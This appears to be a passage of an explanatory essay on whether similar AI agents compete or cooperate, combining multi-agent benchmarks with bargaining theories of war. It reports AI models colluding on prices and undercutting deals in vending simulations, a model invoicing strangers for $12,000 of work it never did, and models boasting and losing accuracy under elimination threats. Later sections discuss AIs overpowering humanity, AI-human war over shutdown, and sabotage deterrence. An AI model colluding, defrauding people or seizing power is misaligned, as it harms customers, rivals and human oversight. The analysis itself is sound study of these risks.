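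In December 2025, Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams across 180 combinations of models, tasks and team designs, giving each the same budget. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide up, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On tasks where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Extra agents also tended to add little or do harm once a single agent could manage about 45% of a task.

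Neither study had teams compete, so both measure how much extra agents add to a team's output, not to its chance of winning. If doubling a team raises its output by only 10%, the larger team has a 52% chance of beating the smaller one at r = 1, instead of the 67% it would have if its output doubled.

Similar agents can also get in each other's way. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each to run on either of two simulated servers. Server A could take six jobs a round and server B two. In 12 runs without any breakdown, agents using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna saw how many requests each server had received. All 16 went to A, the ten that A rejected all went to B, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A. The jobs took four rounds, although the servers could have finished them in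 two.

In another experiment, A had broken down and recovered, but the status report was out of date and still listed it as unavailable. Nine jobs were left, with one round to go. Ezaki and colleagues showed the agents a record of a successful request to A. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs completed is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

When nine copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 had a description of how A might recover and the success record, all nine chose A in all 24 runs. They completed six jobs, with three of the agents adding nothing and B left idle. Seven agents at A and two at B would have completed eight.

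The agents could have done better by choosing at random. If each had independently picked A with 75% probability, they would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average. Ezaki and colleagues tried something similar by giving each agent a number without saying what it was for. Agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread out and completed more jobs when their numbers were all different than when they were all the same, so a small difference between copies can help more than adding another copy.

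Numbers matter more in direct combat. *Combat Models for RTS Games* (Uriarte and Ontañón, 2016) used Lanchester's square law to predict the winners of 6,066 fights in professional players' StarCraft games from each side's units and their strength. The predictions were right 94% of the time. The players were all human experts, so skill was fairly even.

This isn't strong support for the square law. A cruder model, in which an army deals its full damage until it is destroyed, was right 93.6% of the time. The researchers also counted only fights that ended with one army wiped out. In most recorded fights, reinforcements arrived or both sides stopped shooting first, and a player who expects to lose has good reason to retreat.

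### When more sophisticated agents do worse as a group

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that if identical agents crowd together, making them more varied and letting them learn helps only when there is enough to go round.

In each round of Johnson's game, seven agents separately decide whether to request a resource, such as a charging point or a radio channel, that can serve only C of them. If C or fewer ask, those that asked gain a point and the others lose one. If more than C ask, the system overloads, and the agents that didn't ask gain the point instead.

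Each agent runs a very small language model, which reads how many agents asked in recent rounds and predicts the next number. A program turns that prediction into a probability m that there will be room. The agent then asks with probability

pm + (1 − p)(1 − m)

where p is its disposition. If m is 80%, an agent with p = 1 asks 80% of the time, and an agent with p = 0, which bets against its own model, asks 20% of the time.

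Johnson compared five kinds of population. In the simplest, identical agents ask at random. In the most sophisticated, agents run different models, adjust p as they learn, and form groups with others like themselves. The three populations whose agents run different models each played 20 runs of 500 rounds at every capacity from one to six.

When capacity was below about half the number of agents, the simplest population overloaded the system least. Above that point, varied agents that learned almost never overloaded it. Following Johnson's advice, a city with seven electric cars would give every car the same cheap software if it had two charging stations, but would pay for varied software that learns if it had five.

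Group size relative to capacity mostly explains this result. The most sophisticated agents usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent left on its own. When all three members of a group ask for a place at once, they fit if there are four places but cause an overload if there are only two. Still, with two places, forming groups cut overloads by 12 percentage points, because without groups even more agents could act together.

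Johnson set each agent in the simplest population to ask with a probability of exactly C/7, the capacity divided by the number of agents. With one place, more than one of these agents asks in about 26% of rounds, while the most sophisticated population overloaded the system in 92%. But the sophisticated agents don't know the capacity or how many others there are, which weakens the comparison. The result partly shows that good central planning beats learning by trial and error.

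In this game, an agent can win a round without getting a place, much as a driver can be right to avoid a crowded charging station and still have an empty battery. With one place available, agents that followed their model's prediction won 84% of rounds, even though the system overloaded in 92%. Most of those wins must have come from holding back, because agents that ask for a place gain no point when the system overloads.

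Sophistication here means variety, learning and grouping, not skill at planning. Johnson cites separate work in which Dhwanil Mori and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 play the same game, and the larger models did worse than the small ones. Rivals of equal skill that upgrade together can therefore all end up worse off when places are scarce.

Telling agents to compete can also make their work worse. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), four leading models discussed a set of questions with and without a warning that only one could win and the losers would be removed from the platform. The models differed in ability, but the same four took part in both versions.

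| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Hard search questions, share correct | 24% | 20% |
| Research proposals, factual accuracy score | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Persuasive essays, factual accuracy score | 0.50 | 0.26 |

Under the warning, the models also boasted and attacked each other more, especially on tasks with no correct answer. A neutral judge who commented on each round reduced this behavior and improved factual accuracy, but on the search questions, the share of correct answers fell to 10% with the judge.

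### Whether the stronger model wins anyway

Other experiments instead give different models the same resources and see whether the more capable one wins. In Vending-Bench, made by the testing company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine and has a year to make money. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results for three models in both versions.

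| Model | Final balance alone (six runs) | Final balance against the others (four games) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

The model that did best alone also won three of the four shared games. But Grok led Opus by about $1,300 when each played alone, and finished slightly behind it when they competed. Four games are also very few. If the three models were equal, there would still be a one-in-three chance that one of them won at least three. Petersson (2025) found in *Vending-Bench* that every model in the original version had some runs that went badly wrong, for instance because the model forgot its orders, and one such run can change an average a lot.

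An earlier pair of models may have reversed their solo ranking when they competed directly. On a solo leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, Claude Opus 4.7 was third and GPT-5.5 was not in the top six. Blockchain News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* relays a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5.5 won in the competitive version. Altman has an obvious interest in the result, and the report doesn't give the number of games.

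A tiny price difference can decide a shared market. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a July 2026 game in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran neighbouring vending machines and could email each other under false names. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that all three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and that Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15. Sol then charged $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When customers see identical goods side by side, r is close to infinite, so a one-cent lead wins every sale. The lead was easy to copy, and Opus soon cut its own price to $2.14.

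Models differ in their willingness to collude. Andon Labs found that Opus 5 proposed or joined a price-fixing deal in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Opus 5.5 also made less money than Opus 5 when playing alone, which its refusal to collude can't explain, because it had no rivals to collude with.

CodeClash, released by university researchers in November 2025, is a much larger test. Two models each write a program to play a game such as poker or a battle between robots. After every round, they can study the results and improve their code. Eight models played 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds in six games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first overall, but no model was best at every game, so two models with similar overall scores may be far from equal in a particular contest. The best models lost every round against a program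 written by an expert human, but those models are now a year old, so the defeat is weak evidence of how current ones would do.

A lead can also grow during a contest between similar agents. The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) describes a simulated market in which competing agents copied each other and tried to stand out. Their products improved, but the market shifted towards a winner-takes-all outcome.

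### From games to open contests

Most of these experiments give the agents a list of possible moves, a clear score and a short time limit. At the end of November 2026, Andon Labs ran a much less restricted one, in which three leading models thought up their own businesses and ran them with real money. Faisal (2026) explains the rules in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Each model started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. The models could advertise but not send unsolicited messages, and they had to deliver within 24 hours. The table adds up the results listed in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

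| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money over the three days. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite selling nothing, because it spent the least, including only $65 per business on advertising. Fable 5.2 would have won easily if the ranking had been based on sales. Over such a short period, a business that spends money to find customers looks worse than one that does nothing, so the time limit may have decided the ranking more than the models' ability did.

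An earlier Astra model turned $500 into about $15,500 in the vending machine simulation, where customers were already walking past and suppliers answered their email. In the real businesses, however, the models first had to find something that strangers would pay for. The simulation left out this step, so it can't show which model is best at it.

Open contests also allow moves that a game's designer would have ruled out. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment that gave each of seven models $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had any revenue. When email providers blocked one model, Qwen 3.8, for sending too many messages, it billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had never done. The researchers cancelled the invoices. In a longer contest, fraud like this would bring in the police, banks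 and angry customers, none of whom take part in a simulated market.

Giving agents equal starting resources is also artificial. It makes it easier to isolate one factor, but real rivals seldom start with the same amount of money, computing power or access. An experiment can estimate how much a given advantage helps without showing how often real rivals have an advantage that large.

Even within a game, the results can depend on details that seem unimportant. When Ezaki and colleagues told agents that the broken server might recover, 1.4% of the Claude Haiku 5.5 agents tried it after reading a compact status report. That rose to 99.3% with a longer report that gave the same capacity figures but labelled them as delayed and dated each one separately. A real company's agents would read reports in hundreds of different layouts.

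## Whether equals fight or settle

The agents in these experiments had to compete, but real rivals can also make a deal, and usually do. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why they sometimes fight instead.

Suppose A and B both claim a stretch of land. If they fight, A takes all of it with probability p, and the fight costs A c_A and B c_B, measured as fractions of what the land is worth to each. A can then expect p − c_A from fighting, and B can expect 1 − p − c_B. A peaceful split that gives A a share x is better than war for both if

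p − c_A < x < p + c_B

If A's chance of winning, p, is 0.5 and fighting costs each side 0.1 of the prize's value, any split that gives A between 40% and 60% is better for both sides than war. If p is 0.6, the range is 50% to 70%. The range is always as wide as the two costs combined, so some deal exists whenever fighting costs anything, provided that neither side enjoys gambling and they can divide the prize.

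### Winning without a fight

Anything that changes p or the costs changes which deals are possible. The table starts from two equal sides with costs of 0.1 each and changes one thing at a time. The last column is based on a settlement in the middle of the range, though patience can move the result towards either end, as in Rubinstein's model.

| Change | Splits that beat war for both (A's share) | Middle |
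|---|---|---|
| None | 40–60% | 50% |
| A has twice the resources, r = 1 | 57–77% | 67% |
| A has twice the copies, r = 2 | 70–90% | 80% |
| A holds ground that triples the effect of its effort, r = 1 | 65–85% | 75% |
| Fighting costs A half as much | 45–60% | 52.5% |
| A can cut B off from a network, so fighting costs B 0.3 | 40–80% | 60% |

So a side can gain from its resources or position without using them. When Total and Maersk left Iran to avoid American sanctions, the United States got what it wanted from them without imposing any penalty. Persistence affects the outcome through the costs of fighting. Fearon measures these relative to the value of the prize, so a side that cares more about the land has lower costs even if it would lose just as many soldiers.

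### Hidden strength

If each side would lose 10% of the prize's value by fighting, the two can reach a deal as long as their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to less than 120%. If both expect to win 70% of the time, each insists on at least 60% of the prize, so no split satisfies both. Fearon argues that rational sides with the same information would make the same estimate, so a disagreement like this has to come from something that only one side knows.

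Talking doesn't necessarily show which side is stronger, because each side has a reason to exaggerate. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, many Russians looked down on the Japanese army, which kept its methods secret. If Japan had said its soldiers were good, Russia would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how they planned to win would have made it harder for the Japanese to do so.

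A side may risk war even when it knows it is uncertain about its opponent's strength. Suppose A thinks there is a 75% chance that B is weak, in which case A would win 60% of the time, and a 25% chance that B is strong, in which case A would win 40% of the time. Suppose also that each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting. A strong B then refuses anything below 50% of the prize, while a weak B accepts 30%. If A offers 50%, B accepts either way and A keeps 50%. If A offers 30%, A keeps 70% if B is weak and gets an expected 30% from war if B is strong, which averages 60%. A therefore offers 30%, and the two fight one time in four.

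Persistence probably causes this problem most often, because it is so hard to observe. The number of AI copies a rival is running may be almost as hard to observe, but mines, harbours and payment networks are mostly easy to see.

Uncertainty about an opponent's strength explains the start of a war better than its length. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, long enough that both sides should have learned a lot about each other. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) adds that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted.

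### Promises that a stronger rival would break

Two sides can agree about the odds and still fight if the odds are about to change. Suppose the land yields 100 a year for ten years, a war costs each side 50, and the winner keeps the land for good. Side A would have a 30% chance of winning a war this year, but a 70% chance from next year on.

- If B attacks now, it can expect 70% of 1,000, minus 50, which is 650.
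- If B waits, the most A can offer is this year's whole yield of 100. Next year A will be strong enough to offer B only as much as B could get by fighting then, which is 30% of 900, minus 50, or 220. Waiting is therefore worth 320.

B attacks, although both would be better off if A could be held to a promise to stay generous. No court can enforce that promise. If A's chance were going to rise only to 33%, waiting would be worth 653 and B would not attack.

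Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power cause this kind of breakdown in several apparently different situations. Fast growth can produce such shifts. An AI lead that is worth little today can be worth a great deal in a year, so the side behind has reason to act early. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports a laboratory game in which a rising player made offers to a declining one, who could accept or fight. Smaller shifts in power led to fewer fights.

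The same problem arises when the disputed position is itself a source of strength. Israel and Syria could not easily split the Golan Heights in 1967, because whoever gave up the high ground would have been weaker in the next negotiation.

An advantage from striking first also makes promises hard to keep. If each side would win 60% of the time by attacking first and 40% by attacking second, each needs more than half the land to be content with peace, at costs of 0.1 each. They would both prefer an even split to a war, but neither can trust the other not to attack. (The leader and laggard model described earlier is a one-sided version, since only the leader can get its attack in first.)

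Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders had extreme views about the value of attacking first, none argued that this made war unavoidable. A smaller advantage might still matter by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept. If the attacker's chance of winning is 55%, the range shrinks from 40–60% to 45–55%, which leaves less room for bluffing or mistakes.

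The historical record is evidence against the view that strong offensive weapons generally cause wars. Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) concludes that European wars were more common, and bloodier on average, between 1648 and 1789, when defence had the advantage, than in the nineteenth century. One possible reason is that better offence can increase each side's risk of total defeat, making war less attractive to both.

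### Prizes that cannot be divided

Rivals sometimes want something they cannot divide, and this can lead to war. A dispute over who would take the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War in 1870. But rivals can usually add something else to the deal, such as money. For example, only one search engine can be the default on an iPhone, and Google pays Apple for the place.

A and B could also toss a coin for the throne. Each would then expect half its value, compared with 40% from a war between equals. But whoever loses the toss gets nothing and could still expect 40% from fighting, so the loser has good reason to ignore the result. Powell therefore treats indivisible prizes as another case of promises that sides can't keep. Competition for position can raise the same problem, because there may be only one hilltop or one central place in a network.

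### Whether equality makes war more likely

Scholars have long disagreed about whether equal strength keeps the peace. The balance-of-power school holds that it does, because neither side dares to demand much. Its opponents say that a large gap is safer because the weaker side gives way. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski, who developed power transition theory in the 1950s, added that the danger comes when a dissatisfied rising power draws level with the leading one.

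*Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) shows that the first two arguments each describe one of two opposing effects. As A gets stronger, B becomes more willing to accept any particular demand, but A also demands more. In Powell's model, war is least likely when each side's share of the benefits matches its share of the power, so equality is safe only if the current division is also roughly equal. Two equal sides that each hold half the land have nothing to gain by fighting. But if A holds only 20%, a war that A would win half the time is worth 40% of the land to A after costs, so A will demand more.

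The studies Powell reviews disagree. One found equal pairs more peaceful, two found unequal pairs more peaceful, and others found no clear relationship. Another found that equality was associated with peace in the nineteenth century and with war in the twentieth.

Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) examined all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 and found that overwhelming superiority made war less likely. But it ranked fifth of six factors, behind whether the two countries were neighbours, allies, economically advanced or democratic. In the data described earlier on confrontations up to 2014, the difference between equal and unequal pairs was negligible.

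Even if equal strength and war are correlated, equality might not cause wars. Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, explains the correlation by how, when and where states formed. New states tend to appear in clusters, as in Africa around 1960. Neighbours of the same age are often similar in strength, and they may also have unsettled borders to fight over.

Making one side stronger does not reliably prevent war either. *Gravitating toward War* finds that unequal pairs of countries look more peaceful, but that powerful countries get into more conflicts because they have more ability and more reason to fight. An army also weakens with distance, so measuring strength at home may hide which countries are equal where they would fight. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) criticizes earlier work for this and reports that researchers still have no consensus on whether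 equality is dangerous.

The evidence that changes in power matter is more suggestive. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* counts 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. But the researchers chose the cases by hand, and a list of famous rivalries probably leaves out many quiet ones. In one of the peaceful cases, Spain and Portugal divided their overseas claims by treaty in 1494. The pope could threaten to excommunicate a king who broke the terms, so the two countries had something like the outside enforcer that the rivals in Fearon's model lack.

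### Whether rival AIs must fight until one remains

Some writers on AI risk expect several powerful AIs with different goals to fight until one is left. An AI that wants to turn everything into paperclips cannot succeed if another turns everything into pencils. Even a new version of the same AI is a threat if its developers have changed its goal. Waiting is also dangerous, because more rivals keep appearing. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of overpowering humanity today and would then have even odds against one equally strong rival. Its overall chance is 5%. If its chance against humanity doubles to 20% in a year, but it is then one of eight equally strong AIs, its overall chance falls to 2.5%.

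But opposed goals are not enough to cause a war. If the paperclip and pencil AIs are equally strong and each would lose 10% of the available material in a war, each expects 40% from fighting and 50% from an even split. They would need another reason to fight.

Equals might fight to avoid having to stay armed. Powell points out that peace can use up more resources than war if both sides have to guard against each other indefinitely. Suppose each AI gets half the material but has to use a fifth of its share for defence forever. Peace is then worth 40% of the total to each. If a war would destroy 10% of everything and let the winner disarm, each AI has an even chance of getting the remaining 90%, which is worth 45% on average. Both would do better still by disarming and keeping half each, if they could trust each other to do it.

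Advanced AIs might find trust easier than governments do. Jesse Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, suggests that each could let a rival inspect copies of it, or that they could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human-level abilities.) Clifton gives several reasons why they might still fight. AIs may be able to start a destructive war before they learn to make themselves transparent. A competitor could get ahead while others take the time to build a transparent successor. Some minds may be too complicated for anyone to check.

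The ability to make more credible promises can even cause fights. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If verifying the other's commitment takes time, both may lock in their demands before learning that they are incompatible. Each AI is trying to commit first, so speed is part of the problem here too.

The group's preferred remedy is to make failed bargaining less destructive without changing what either side demands. For example, the AIs could agree to honour the result of a simulated war. If two equals would each lose 10% of what is at stake by fighting a real war, each could expect 50% from a simulated one instead of 40%. But a side with less to fear from failed talks may demand more, so its rival will join only if it can check that this hasn't happened. Unless its commitment is binding, the loser of the simulation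 also has the same reason to cheat as the loser of a coin toss.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to AIs with roughly as much power as humanity, and thinks war between the two sides is fairly likely. Goldstein, a philosopher, gives three main reasons:

- The sides would disagree about who would win. Test scores don't translate into chances in a war, nobody has fought one like it, and people may be overconfident.
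- AI abilities may jump suddenly, so people couldn't trust a deal to last. Some of the most important disputes would be about power itself, such as whether people may switch an AI off or whether it may improve itself.
- A war would be harder to limit. Human enemies can agree to spare cities or stop at a coastline, but AIs may have no cities or territory to spare in return.

Most of these reasons are weaker for two countries with similar AIs. Both have cities, and similar systems would probably assess the evidence in similar ways. But either country's AI could still make a sudden jump in ability. Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better, capping their growth, and giving AIs territory or a role in democratic institutions. A cap would directly address sudden jumps, but countries would have to trust each other to obey it.

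### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes an answer that needs less trust. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if one country tries to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals sabotage the project, because it could be disastrous for them whether that country keeps control of the AI or loses it. No country makes the attempt because each expects to be sabotaged.

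Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of possible responses in which rivals first spy, then secretly corrupt training runs, then openly attack power or cooling systems, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. To keep the arrangement stable, they want governments to explain the ladder to each other in advance, build data centres away from cities, and allow some inspection.

In Fearon's terms, the threat is meant to prevent the sudden shift in power that makes promises unreliable. B need not trust A to stay generous next year if B can stop A from becoming much stronger. But an attack that is easy enough to be a believable threat is also tempting to carry out. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued in a 2025 commentary that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under this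 plan countries would strike at a project before it has harmed anyone.

They would also have to know when to strike. The satellite estimate of computing power at Huawei's Inner Mongolia site had an almost fourfold range, and satellites can't show what the chips are working on. A breakthrough in algorithms might leave no visible trace. If a government reviewed the evidence every month and had a 2% chance each time of wrongly concluding that its rival was about to succeed, it would have a 52% chance of at least one false alarm over three years.

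David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the line countries must not cross should be earlier than in the MAIM proposal, because rivals may have too little time to react once AI is speeding up its own development. An earlier line gives them more time, but it also forbids more ordinary research, so companies and governments have more reason to cross it.

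Sabotage may only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. The attack did not start a war, which is some evidence that a country can sabotage a rival without starting one. But Iran was far weaker than the United States and Israel, which are widely believed to be responsible, and a country equal to its attacker would be better able to hit back. It could also spread its computing over many sites or move it underground. If only one side managed this, only that side could still threaten the other's projects.
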